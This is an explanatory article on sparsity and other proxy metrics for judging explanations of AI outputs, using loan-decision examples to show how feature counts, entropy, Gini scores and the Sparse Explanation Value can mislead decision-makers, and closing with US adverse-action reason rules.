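# Sparsity and other proxy metrics for explanation quality, and what they miss about decisions

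## What is a proxy metric for explanation quality?

A proxy metric for explanation quality is a formal score that researchers use to judge explanations of an AI system's outputs without testing them on people. Explainable AI, the field that develops such explanations, has many methods but no agreed way to rank them, so researchers often use a score that a computer can calculate, such as how few features an explanation uses. They really want to know whether the explanation helps anyone, and the score stands in for that.

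Suppose a model recommends declining a loan application, and a loan officer has to accept the recommendation, overrule it or ask the applicant for more documents. An explanation should mainly help her tell the applications that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If she knows that the applicant's income fell last year only because of parental leave, and the explanation shows that this fall drove the recommendation, she has a reason to overrule it. She may also need to justify her decision in the file. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists both purposes for people who use AI systems: deciding whether and how to act on an output, and justifying the action. An explanation that doesn't improve her decisions fails at its main purpose, even if it is short and pleasant to read.

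In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for explanations to incompleteness, meaning that designers cannot write down everything they want from a system and so cannot test for all of it. In one of their examples, a bank may want a fair lending model but have no complete definition of fairness to program into it. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice what the definition left out. They see no need for explanations where mistakes have minor consequences or where long use has shown that a system works.

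### The basic terms

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output, shown to a person along with the output. A feature is one input the model uses, such as income.

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. For the loan application, it might give existing debt −0.30, income −0.20 and years in the present job +0.05, where a negative number means the feature pushed the model towards declining. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have changed the output. For the same application, it might be that the model would have recommended approval if the existing debt had been 4,000 euros lower.

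Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. If the attribution ranks debt highest but the model relied on the applicant's postcode, the officer who rechecks the debt figures is checking the wrong thing. Stumpf, Teso and Daly call this property fidelity in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They treat it as objective because it does not depend on how anyone reads the explanation. A common test is to mask the features that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes.

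Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output with the explanation's help. To measure it, a researcher could give a loan officer applications with explanations, have her guess "approve" or "decline" for each, and count how often her guess matches the model's output. The score doesn't depend on whether the model's decision is correct, so she gets a point for predicting that the model will decline an applicant who would have repaid in full.

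Neither property is the same as usefulness, which is how much an explanation improves a decision-maker's results on a stated task. The officer could know exactly what the model will do, and why, and still not know whether it is right. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the applicant's side, in which a counterfactual explanation can match the model perfectly but be worthless because it requires the applicant to be a different age.

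A proxy metric is any score for explanation quality that can be computed without human participants. The masking test produces one such score. Sparsity is another, and has several formulas; it measures how few features an explanation uses or how strongly its weight is concentrated on a few. Simulatability in the sense above is not a proxy metric, because a person has to do the guessing.

### Three levels of evaluation

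When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017, researchers mostly evaluated interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what task they do.

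Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real people doing the real task. At the bank, loan officers would decide on applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher would count, for example, how many of the model's errors they catch. A shorter or partial version of the task also qualifies if the participants are still experts in the field. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest measuring, as a baseline, how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

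Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Laypeople recruited online could judge short descriptions of invented applicants, which costs less than hiring loan officers and allows a larger sample. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three possible designs:

- Participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, which is a test of simulatability.
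- Participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher adopts a formal definition of a good explanation and computes a score from it, without human subjects. At the bank, the researcher could simply count the features in each attribution and prefer the method with the lower count.

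Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the regulariser (a penalty added during training to push the model towards some property, such as using few features). In their examples, showing that a new method gives sparser models than its rivals bears on interpretability only if experiments with people have shown that sparsity is the right thing to aim for.

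They allow that a proxy may also be appropriate when a method is not yet mature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. The ethical exception is fairly narrow. The exception for immature methods is looser because it comes with no test for maturity, so a researcher with a new method can nearly always claim it.

The condition also leaves open how far a validation on one task applies to others. Even if laypeople predict a model's output better with five features than with twenty, loan officers may not make fewer bad decisions with five. Doshi-Velez and Kim list which proxies are best for which real applications as an open problem. They imagined a large matrix with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each cell measuring how well that method served that task. They admitted that it would be expensive to fill, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.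 In the meantime, they asked researchers to match their claims to their evidence, so that a paper with only proxy scores claims only a better score.

### Why researchers use proxies anyway

Researchers use proxy metrics partly because experiments with people are hard to run. Even a simple experiment takes money, time and often an ethics board's approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim grant that this may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage. Researchers can compute a proxy metric for thousands of explanations overnight, and another laboratory can check the result by running the same code on the same explanations.

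A formal score can also go into a training objective. A program can count the features in each explanation at every training step and penalise the surplus, whereas asking a loan officer at every step whether the explanations have improved would be impractical. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe what remains, once a proxy has a formula, as an optimisation problem. It is often an awkward one, because counts change in jumps rather than smoothly. Methods that generate counterfactual explanations commonly build their own metrics into the search. A good score on the same metric is then weak evidence that the explanations are good. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

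Another argument for proxies is that people are bad at judging faithfulness. Suppose the attribution for the loan application gives heavy weight to the applicant's phone model. The officer cannot tell by looking whether the credit model really picked up that pattern or the attribution method went wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) make this point generally in *Unifying VXAI* and add that an explanation can look plausible without being faithful. Stumpf and colleagues therefore want technical checks of an explanation before any user study.

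This is a good argument, but it covers only faithfulness. A score that compares an explanation with the model measures something that a user study would measure badly. Sparsity, by contrast, matters because a person has to read the features, so a feature count is a guess about readers that only testing with readers can confirm. Dembinsky and colleagues concede this, describing brevity as a proxy for interpretability, which only evaluation with people can establish.

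### How common proxies are

*Unifying VXAI*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, is by its authors' account the most extensive inventory of these metrics so far. They screened 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant of one. From these they collected more than 400 metrics and merged them into 41 groups of similar ones.

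The groups vary a lot in size. Comparing explanations with a dataset of known correct ones accounts for 119 publications, 69 of which used reasons that people had marked as correct. Tests that change the input according to the explanation, to see whether the output changes, account for 75. Measures of the explanation's size, including feature counts, account for 51. Half of the groups contain five publications or fewer. The counts exclude papers that merely applied an existing metric, so they show how much effort has gone into inventing proxies but understate how often researchers rely on them.

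The review does not show what share of these metrics come with a stated user or task. It sorts metrics by the quality they are meant to capture, the type of explanation they apply to, and how much access to the model and data they require. It calls this last criterion "contextuality", meaning technical context. In 13 of the 41 groups, the score requires no access to the model, only the explanation and at most the input. The review excludes work that evaluated explanations only with people. It also considered a property from an earlier framework that concerned the needs of specific users, but dropped it as too subjective for proxies to measure.

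The metrics in the inventory that come closest to involving a user are probably a group that checks whether the changes proposed by a counterfactual explanation are feasible, for instance that none of them alters the applicant's age or sex. This group is based on seven publications.

Dembinsky and colleagues note that few of the metrics have a threshold that separates a good explanation from a poor one, and that a bad explanation can easily score well on some of them. For example, a method that names the same concept whatever the input would be perfectly consistent and very concise, but almost certainly wrong about the model. They also state that automatic scores cannot replace people's assessments of whether an explanation helps in practice.

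Human studies of explanations are rare, though estimates of how rare differ widely. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and found a human study of any kind in 128 of them (0.7%). Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11% and claimed tests of faithfulness in 56%.

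Much of the gap probably comes from how the papers were counted. A keyword search includes papers that mention interpretability only in passing, and Suh and colleagues looked for human studies only among the 253 papers whose wording suggested them, so 0.7% is likely too low for papers that propose explanations. The 11% figure relies on a language model's classifications, which were checked by hand on just 25 answers and were right on 88% of them. It also excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. By either figure, most of this research does not meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition within the same paper and would have to rely on someone else's experiments for validation.

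### Whom the explanation serves

Whether an explanation helps in practice depends on whom it is for, and a single loan model has several audiences. One is the loan officer, who has to decide on one application, probably with others waiting. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim for decision-makers like her as appropriate trust, which here means relying on the model when this is warranted and not otherwise.

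The applicant has other decisions to make: whether to contest the refusal, or what to change before applying again. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that applicants may also want to know whether the system discriminates against a group they belong to. The organisation that deploys the system wants to know whether it can inform staff decisions and cut costs. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people with little technical knowledge who could be affected by automated decisions, concludes that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

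The developer wants to find out why the model goes wrong and decide what to fix. She can spend an afternoon on a single odd case, so a list of fifty features may suit her better than a list of three. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs. They used these explanations to audit models before release, and organisations seldom passed them on to end users.

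A regulator or auditor must decide whether the system as a whole meets a standard. For that purpose, Stumpf and colleagues look for explanations that are faithful and stable and that cover as many cases as possible, and set aside how well the officer and model perform together. Lending makes the auditor's work harder because nobody learns whether the applicants a bank refused would have repaid.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal documentation regulators ask for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. For the loan model, an attribution cut down to its three largest features may suit the officer but omit the postcode's small, steady contribution, which a regulator would most want to see.

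The explanation a person needs can also change within one role. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model while learning to use it, but wants the reasons for a particular patient's score when seeing that patient. A loan officer's needs may likewise differ between her first week with a model and a later decision on an application. Even if experiments had validated a feature count for one of these situations, it would still need testing for the other.

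## How is the sparsity of an explanation measured?

Sparsity can be a property of a model or of an explanation, and writers don't always make clear which they mean. A sparse model uses few features in total, while a sparse explanation shows few features for one output, however many the model uses. For example, a loan model with eighty inputs can have explanations that list only three.

A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, is sparse when few of its coefficients are non-zero. In *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) call sparsity the typical proxy for interpretability in such models. They also point out that EU law promises citizens an explanation rather than a sparse model.

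If a model uses only four features, a faithful explanation never needs a fifth. But a short explanation implies very little about the model. If an explanation lists three of a model's eighty features, its feature count is three whether the other seventy-seven had almost no effect on the decision about an applicant or had many small effects that together outweigh the three.

### The main formulas

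Let a₁, …, aₙ be the attributions that an explanation gives to n features. The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero attributions, called the L0 norm and written ‖a‖₀. Many attribution methods give almost every feature a tiny non-zero value, so this count is often close to n and uninformative. Researchers then count only attributions above a cut-off. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which deals with explanations of text models, uses the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that score at least 0.1 in absolute value. A lower share is better, but a share of zero is bad because it means no token stood out.

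A second measure divides the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares:

L1/L2 = (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) / √(a₁² + … + aₙ²)

The ratio of an explanation's L1 norm to its L2 norm is 1 when a single feature carries all the weight and √n when all n features carry the same weight, so a lower ratio means a sparser explanation.

Entropy also runs from concentrated to even. The researcher first turns the attributions into shares of the total, pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), and then computes

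H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where a share of zero adds nothing. The result, in units called nats, is 0 for a single feature and ln n for n equal ones. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) credits this use of entropy to Umang Bhatt and colleagues and cautions that, although convenient to compute, it may not match how people think of complexity. The same paper describes a count that involves the model as well: the smallest number of important features one has to keep for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance.

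The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is also common. With the absolute values in ascending order, a₍₁₎ to a₍ₙ₎, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (a₍ₖ₎ / ‖a‖₁) · (n − k + 0.5)/n

and higher is sparser. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives 1 as the score for a single non-zero attribution. Strictly, the formula gives 1 − 1/n, which is practically 1 for an image with thousands of pixels but only 0.8 for a loan form with five fields, so Gini scores from datasets of very different sizes are hard to compare.

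Sparsity measures also differ in how they treat features that play no part in an explanation. *Explanation Space* (2024), on time series, requires a sparsity score to improve when zeros are added to an explanation. The Gini index meets this requirement, while the count, the L1/L2 ratio and the entropy stay the same. The requirement makes sense for describing how selective the explanation was, but less sense for a loan officer, who reads the same three features whether the form had five fields or fifty.

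For a counterfactual explanation, sparsity is usually the number of features whose values differ between the original input and the changed one. "Approval if the debt had been 4,000 euros lower" scores 1. Proximity is a separate measure of how far the values move, so a counterfactual that changes six features slightly can be closer to the original than one that changes a single feature a lot. A counterfactual can score well on both and still be unrealistic. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) shows two counterfactuals for a brain-activity recording. One is a real recording from the dataset, at a distance of 38.29. The other is synthetic, sparser and much closer, at 3.88, but it contains a spike that puts it outside the range of the real data.

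The sparsity of a rationale is measured as the number of words in it divided by the number in the whole text. A 12-word rationale from a 60-word note scores 0.2. A 600-word rationale from a 3,000-word contract gets the same score, though few people would call 600 words brief.

### Two explanations that the formulas rank differently

Suppose two methods explain the same loan recommendation using the same five features. Method A gives the attributions (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) and method B gives (3, 3, 3, 0, 0).

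| Measure | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero attributions | 5 | 3 | B |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.23 | 1.10 | B |
| L1/L2 ratio | 1.58 | 1.73 | A |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |

For A, the absolute values add up to 10 and the squares to 40, so the ratio is 10/√40. For B, it is 9/√27. The entropy of B is ln 3 because three features have equal shares.

The measures disagree because they give different weight to A's four small attributions, which is easier to see on a common scale. An explanation with k equal attributions has a count of k, an L1/L2 ratio of √k and an entropy of ln k, so squaring the ratio and taking the exponential of the entropy converts both into an equivalent number of equal features. B scores 3 on every measure, while A scores 5 by the count, about 3.4 by the entropy and 2.5 by the ratio. In the count, each 1 contributes as much as the 6, whereas the squares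 in the ratio give the 1s very little weight. The entropy lies in between. If the four small attributions were 0.5 instead of 1, A's entropy would drop to 0.91, or about 2.5 equal features, and A would be sparser than B by that measure too.

Minor technical choices can also reverse the ranking. If the researcher counts only features with more than 15% of the total weight, A has one such feature and B has three. The formula in *Explanation Space* first rescales the attributions so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. This turns A into (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gets a perfect score, while B scores below 0.5.

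All of these answers are arithmetically correct. If the loan officer checks every feature on the list, she makes three checks with B and five with A. If she only has time for one check, A is better because it singles out a feature, whereas B weights three features equally. A claim that one method gives sparser explanations than another therefore means little without the formula, and the choice of formula should depend on what the reader will do with the list.

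### Keeping the top features or adding a penalty

There are two common ways to make an explanation sparse. The first is to compute all the attributions, keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. With k = 3, B is unchanged. A becomes (6, 1, 1, 0, 0), which loses a fifth of its total weight, and the choice of which two of the four equal features to keep is arbitrary. Discarding these attributions also lowers A's entropy to about 0.74, below B's 1.10, so entropy now ranks A as sparser than B, the reverse of their order before the cut.

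Fixing k does make comparisons fairer. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares methods that highlight single tokens with methods that highlight interactions between tokens or longer spans, and allows each the same number of items for a given input. It then scores the lists by entropy, on the grounds that the top k items should differ clearly in importance. B would get the worst possible score for a list of three. But if the model relied on three features equally, B is accurate and a more uneven explanation would be false.

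The second way is to add a penalty for size to whatever the training or search procedure minimises. For linear models the best-known version is the LASSO, which minimises

error + λ(|β₁| + … + |β_d|)

where the β are the coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the L1 norm because the count itself is so awkward to optimise, although Bersimas and colleagues note that mixed-integer methods can now handle sparse regression at scale. The L1 penalty pushes weak coefficients all the way to zero.

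A researcher can do the same to a finished explanation by looking for new attributions b that stay close to the old ones but have a small L1 norm, minimising ½Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² + λΣ|bᵢ|. The solution moves each attribution towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 1, A becomes (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (2, 2, 2, 0, 0). The penalty therefore lets the number of features vary from case to case, while the top-k rule fixes it in advance. The penalty also shrinks the attributions that remain, so an officer sees a 5 where the method computed a 6. Researchers use versions of both approaches to train sparse autoencoders, which represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features.

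A sparsity penalty on the model, unlike one on the explanation, changes the recommendations and usually makes them somewhat less accurate. It also may not be the best way to get short explanations. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) hypothesizes that adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to mislead it, produces much sparser attributions than an L1 penalty does at comparable accuracy.

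Some attribution methods also have a setting that controls concentration. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) weights the features with a "temperature". A low value puts most of the weight on the few features to which the model is most sensitive, and a high value spreads it out. Other researchers try to minimise entropy to help the reader, but this method keeps the entropy of its weights as high as it can while still favouring the sensitive features, because very concentrated weights make an attribution change a lot when the input changes slightly.

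A high sparsity score also does not guarantee that an explanation kept the right features. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) compared 20 attribution methods on neural networks that detect internet domain names generated by malware. They measured sparsity by rescaling the attributions to between 0 and 1 and checking how many were close to 0. They measured faithfulness by masking up to ten of the highest-ranked characters in a domain name, either removing or replacing them. When they multiplied the two scores, the sparsest method fell to third place in the removal test and tenth in the replacement test.

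### Where the preference for few features comes from

The usual justification for brief explanations is that people can take in only a limited amount. Dembinsky and colleagues give this reason and cite George Miller's 1956 paper on memory, which put the number of items a person can hold in mind at about seven. This supports the general idea that a list can be too long, but it is weak support for any particular length because Miller was writing about what people can retain. A loan officer has the list in front of her and has to understand the items and weigh them against each other, which may be harder or easier than remembering them.

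The other reason is that sparse explanations are thought to be easier to read, though only some papers say that this is an assumption. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, says it is an assumption that concise explanations are easier to interpret. *H-Sets* presents its Gini score as an evaluation of comprehensibility without that caveat.

Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations and found that most researchers agreed a good counterfactual should be sparse but did not specify how many features it should change. Those who did gave numbers ranging from 1–2 to 8–30. Keane and colleagues trace the preference for sparsity to intuition, sometimes with a loose reference to research on working memory. Only 36 of the 117 papers they examined included any user study. The studies usually cited as evidence that counterfactuals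 help people used explanations with a single change, so they could not show whether two or five changes would be better or worse.

In 2020, Maximilian Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm ran early direct tests of sparsity, varying the number of changes in the counterfactuals they showed to people. Participants rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with only one. This is evidence against assuming that the sparsest explanation is always the best. But the tests measured ratings, and people may prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

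Keane and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many counterfactuals have one change, two changes, and so on up to five, and they suggest up to three as a rough definition of a good one. They say the best number probably differs between tables, text and images, and they favour a low limit partly because it makes methods easier to tell apart. That is sensible for designing a benchmark, but it doesn't establish how much information a loan officer can use. Some later formulas don't fix the number. Dembinsky and colleagues list one that penalises only the items beyond the first k, which is probably closer to how people read, though someone still has to choose k.

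### Short explanations that are still hard to understand

Even a model with two features can confuse people. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts a child's age from standardised height and weight, with coefficients of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. The negative coefficient seems to mean that heavier children are younger, although weight generally rises with age. To make sense of it, the reader has to know that height and weight are closely correlated and that the model already includes height. An explanation that introduces the weight coefficient first has an error of 4.74 at that step, compared with 2.04 for a model with no features. Introducing height first gives an error of 1.13. Both explanations end at the same model and have the same feature count, but starting with weight makes the predictions worse at the first step.

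Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue more broadly that when algorithms derive equations from data, interpretability should mean understanding the mechanism, and that sparsity sometimes doesn't help with this. A popular method called SINDy searches a user-supplied library of candidate terms for a combination of only a few that fits how a physical system changes over time. Researchers in this area often call the resulting equation interpretable because it is short. Rowan and Doostan do not object to sparsity as a mathematical tool for fitting.

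How easily a reader can interpret a short equation depends largely on whether they know its terms. A physicist who sees that an object's acceleration is proportional to its distance from a resting point, with a minus sign, recognises a spring. An equally short equation may be harder to interpret if it relates two latent variables, quantities that a neural network constructed while compressing the data. Rowan and Doostan criticise one study of this kind for claiming that its equations were interpretable without indicating how to interpret their variables. They also doubt whether a discovery can be both new and interpretable where prior knowledge is lacking, since the reader has nothing to connect the terms to.

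This objection applies to feature counts in general, because a count treats every feature as equally easy to understand. A credit model may use "income" and "existing debt", but also "component 7", a weighted mixture of forty items from the applicant's account history. An explanation that lists only component 7 has the best possible score on the count, the ratio and the entropy, but the loan officer would not know what to check.

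## Can the number of features shown change a decision?

The number of features shown can change a decision, even when every contribution shown is accurate. In an invented example, a linear model scores a loan application on five features. It adds up their contributions and recommends approval if the total is above zero.

| Features shown | Last feature added | Contribution | Running sum | Verdict from the sum |
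|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | +1.4 | +1.4 | Approve |
| 2 | Short credit history | −1.2 | +0.2 | Approve |
| 3 | Existing debt | −0.9 | −0.7 | Decline |
| 4 | Savings | +0.8 | +0.1 | Approve |
| 5 | Recent change of address | −0.6 | −0.5 | Decline |

The total is −0.5, so the model recommends declining. An explanation that keeps only the largest contributions lists them in the order of the table. A reader who infers the recommendation by adding up the contributions shown gets "approve" from one or two features, "decline" from three, "approve" from four and "decline" from all five.

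So she is right with three features and wrong with four. As she adds the five features one at a time, her running sum is off from the true total by 1.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, so the fourth feature increases her error. A feature count does not show this, because its score improves with every feature dropped.

A designer can check in advance whether a shortened list is safe to add up by summing the absolute values of the omitted contributions. If that total is smaller than the absolute value of the sum shown, the omitted features cannot reverse the verdict. None of the shortened lists in the example passes this check. With four features shown, the omitted contribution is 0.6, which is larger than the 0.1 shown. The list of three gives the right verdict only because the two features it omits, savings and the change of address, happen to mostly cancel out.

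### When the officer sees the verdict too

A loan officer normally sees the model's recommendation next to the explanation, so she doesn't need to infer the recommendation from the features shown. But the number of features can still change her decision.

Suppose she knows that the change of address is a recording error. The applicant has lived in the same flat for nine years, and a clerk typed the wrong date. If the explanation shows four features, she finds nothing wrong with any of them and lets the decline stand. If it shows five, she sees that the error lowered the applicant's score by 0.6. She removes it, gets a score of +0.1 and approves the loan.

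Her approval is only as reliable as the model's prediction for the corrected application, and 0.1 is a narrow margin. But she based it on the applicant's real circumstances, which she could not have done with the shorter list. The fifth feature's value to the bank over a year depends on how often such errors occur and how much each kind of wrong decision costs.

A longer list isn't better in general. If the officer knew nothing about the address, the fifth feature would only take up her time. If she wrongly believed that the address was an error, seeing it listed would lead her to approve a loan that the model had declined for good reasons.

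One compromise is to add a line for everything omitted, in this case "all other features: −0.6". The numbers then add up, and the officer can see that the omitted features together outweigh the application's 0.5 shortfall. But she won't see which features are responsible unless she chooses to open the full list.

Showing the features that caused the decline works better. Ranking by size gives two of the first four places to income and savings, which count in the applicant's favour. An officer deciding whether to overrule a decline mostly needs to see what caused it, which here was the credit history, the debt and the change of address. Those three features include the error, and any one of them would be enough to reverse the recommendation, since each took away more than 0.5.

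### The fewest changes that reverse the output

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), the smallest number of features that must be set to reference values to flip the model's output. The reference values come from a typical case, such as the average approved applicant.

To compute the SEV, a program marks each feature 1 if it keeps the applicant's own value and 0 if it takes the reference value. With p features there are 2ᵖ possible strings of ones and zeros, or 32 for the invented loan's five features. The program starts with all ones, the applicant's actual values, and switches each feature to 0 alone, then each pair, and so on until the output flips. The SEV is the number of zeros at that point.

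The reference for the loan is an approved applicant whose credit history, debt and address each contribute 0, and whose income and savings contribute +0.5 and +0.3. Setting only the credit history to its reference value raises the application's score from −0.5 to +0.7. Changing only the debt gives +0.4, and changing only the address gives +0.1. The SEV is 1 because changing any one of these three features is enough to make the score positive.

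These three explanations are very different for the applicant, because lengthening a credit history takes years, lowering a debt takes months, and correcting an address takes a phone call. All three are equally sparse and none can be made sparser, so a program that only minimises the SEV may report whichever feature it tries first.

Sun and colleagues recognize that a case can have several shortest explanations. In one of their examples, which involves housing, loan size and education, either of two pairs of features would turn a high credit risk into a low one. They count the method's ability to offer alternatives as a strength. It is a strength if the bank passes on all the alternatives, but the applicant in the invented case would then be reading about three features again.

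They also define SEV plus, which works in the opposite direction. It starts from the reference and counts how many of the applicant's own values are needed to turn an approval into a decline. In the example, the reference has a total of +0.8. The short credit history alone lowers it to −0.4 and the debt alone lowers it to −0.1, so SEV plus is also 1. The change of address alone lowers it only to +0.2, which is still an approval, so no one-feature explanation under SEV plus would mention the recording error.

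A bank can also bar certain features from the explanation. Sun and colleagues give the example of age, which applicants can't change. Leaving age out makes the explanation more practical as advice. But if age did drive the decision, the applicant would be shown other features instead, and a regulator looking for age discrimination would learn nothing from the notice.

### Why measure sparsity for each decision?

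The argument for SEV is that a loan applicant cares about the decision on his own loan and usually has no access to the model, so the total number of features in it matters little to him. Sun and colleagues describe an applicant who is refused a large loan for having no credit history, despite having a job, a bank account and no criminal record. His lack of credit history is enough to explain the refusal, however many features the model has.

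They conclude that requiring the whole model to be sparse is stricter than necessary, because different decisions can depend on different features. On real datasets, most of the ordinary classifiers they trained already had a low average SEV, roughly below 3. By contrast, they say, common methods for counterfactual explanations look for the smallest overall change that produces a different output, which tends to alter many features slightly.

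The argument is convincing about length. SEV also has an advantage over a shortened attribution, because the program runs the model on the changed application. The reader can therefore trust that the output flips, whereas someone who adds up four of five contributions can be misled about the output. But an SEV explanation describes one way to reverse the decision, and the applicant or the officer may need a different one.

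### Implausible changes

Reference values can also make a sparse explanation unrealistic. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history. If the reference is an average approved applicant, the explanation could be that 15 years of credit history would have changed the decision. This explanation involves only one change and is true of the model, but he would have had to start borrowing at age six.

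They therefore add two criteria to sparsity. Closeness is how near the explanation or its reference is to the original case, and credibility is how typical the changed case would be of the people who get the other output. Sparsity and closeness trade off, because a single feature is more likely to flip the output when it is taken from a more distant reference. Distant references therefore give shorter explanations.

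They mainly propose replacing the single average with several references. A clustering algorithm divides the cases with the opposite output into groups, and each applicant is compared with the centre of the nearest group, so a young borrower can be compared with other young borrowers. Because there are only a few centres, an expert can inspect them all before the bank uses them. A second version shifts each reference value slightly in the direction that favours a flip, which can shorten the explanation. A third version, for decision trees, looks for the nearest branch that ends in the other output.

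If an explanation still describes an unlikely person, the program can keep setting features to their reference values until the result looks typical. This makes the explanation longer, and Sun and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide when to stop.

One of their examples comes from a dataset on home-equity credit. The applicant has an external risk score of 69, 10 satisfactory accounts and a revolving credit burden of 117%, and has never been late on 90% of his accounts. The four methods give these explanations:

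| Method | Features changed | Values that flip the output |
|---|---|---|
| Single average | 3 | Risk score 72.65, satisfactory accounts 21.47, revolving burden 22.39% |
| Nearest cluster | 3 | Risk score 81, satisfactory accounts 26, revolving burden 12% |
| Shifted reference | 2 | Risk score 78, revolving burden 9% |
| Decision tree | 1 | Never late on 100% of accounts |

The sparsest explanation is probably the least useful to this applicant, because he can't undo a late payment. The two-feature explanation uses one fewer feature than the single average but requires larger changes in the other two. The three explanations that include a risk score also don't specify what he would have to do to raise it. Even the cluster method, which is designed for closeness, requires a larger change than the single average on all three features in this case.

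Over seven datasets, including credit, hospital and criminal justice records, the clusters brought the explanations closer to the original cases. On three of the datasets, covering recidivism, diabetes and German credit, the cluster method sometimes did better on both closeness and sparsity, although Sun and colleagues had expected it to lose some sparsity. Shifting the references sometimes shortened the explanations substantially without making them less credible. SEV explanations changed fewer features than those from four other counterfactual methods, but Sun and colleagues point out that the other methods weren't designed for sparsity.

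All of these results are proxy scores. Closeness was the largest change in any one feature, and credibility was a probability from a statistical model of the cases with the opposite output. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Delaney and colleagues in which people wrote counterfactuals that resembled typical members of the other group rather than borderline cases. That supports comparing applicants with typical cases, but it doesn't show that an explanation with one changed feature helps them more than an explanation with two or three.

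In the same paper, Sun and colleagues also train models to have a low SEV. For neural networks and similar models, a penalty during training discourages decisions that no single feature can reverse. For decision trees, a program searches all the trees that are about equally accurate and picks the one with the lowest average SEV, which reached the minimum of 1.00. They report no loss of accuracy. But a model trained so that nearly every decline has an SEV of 1 may be more exposed to clerical errors, even if it is easier to explain. If setting one feature to its reference value would reverse a decline, then one wrong entry for that feature could have caused it, as the wrong address did in the invented loan.

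SEV also treats features as if each could change alone. Suppose the applicant in the invented example uses his savings to pay off his debt. Removing the debt raises his total from −0.5 to +0.4, but spending the savings takes away 0.8. He ends up at −0.4 and is still declined, so the advice is useless to him even though it was correct about the model. Sun and colleagues name such causal links as a limitation. A program could avoid the impossible combinations, but only if someone first specified which features affect which.

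### The four reasons in US credit rules

For decades, US lenders have had to choose how many reasons to give for declining an application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulation sets no specific number, but more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

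A major revision of Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 left this guidance in place. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes: ending liability for policies with discriminatory effects, narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricting credit programmes for particular groups. None of them concerns the reasons for a denial.

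The comment offers no evidence for the number four, but the purpose of giving reasons is better documented. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with the legislative history of the 1976 amendments to the act, which mentions a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and overstretched finances as things a declined applicant would benefit from knowing. In *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1999), a proposal to revise the regulation, the Federal Reserve Board gave two purposes for the notice: it lets some applicants identify and fix credit problems, and it may help detect unlawful discrimination.

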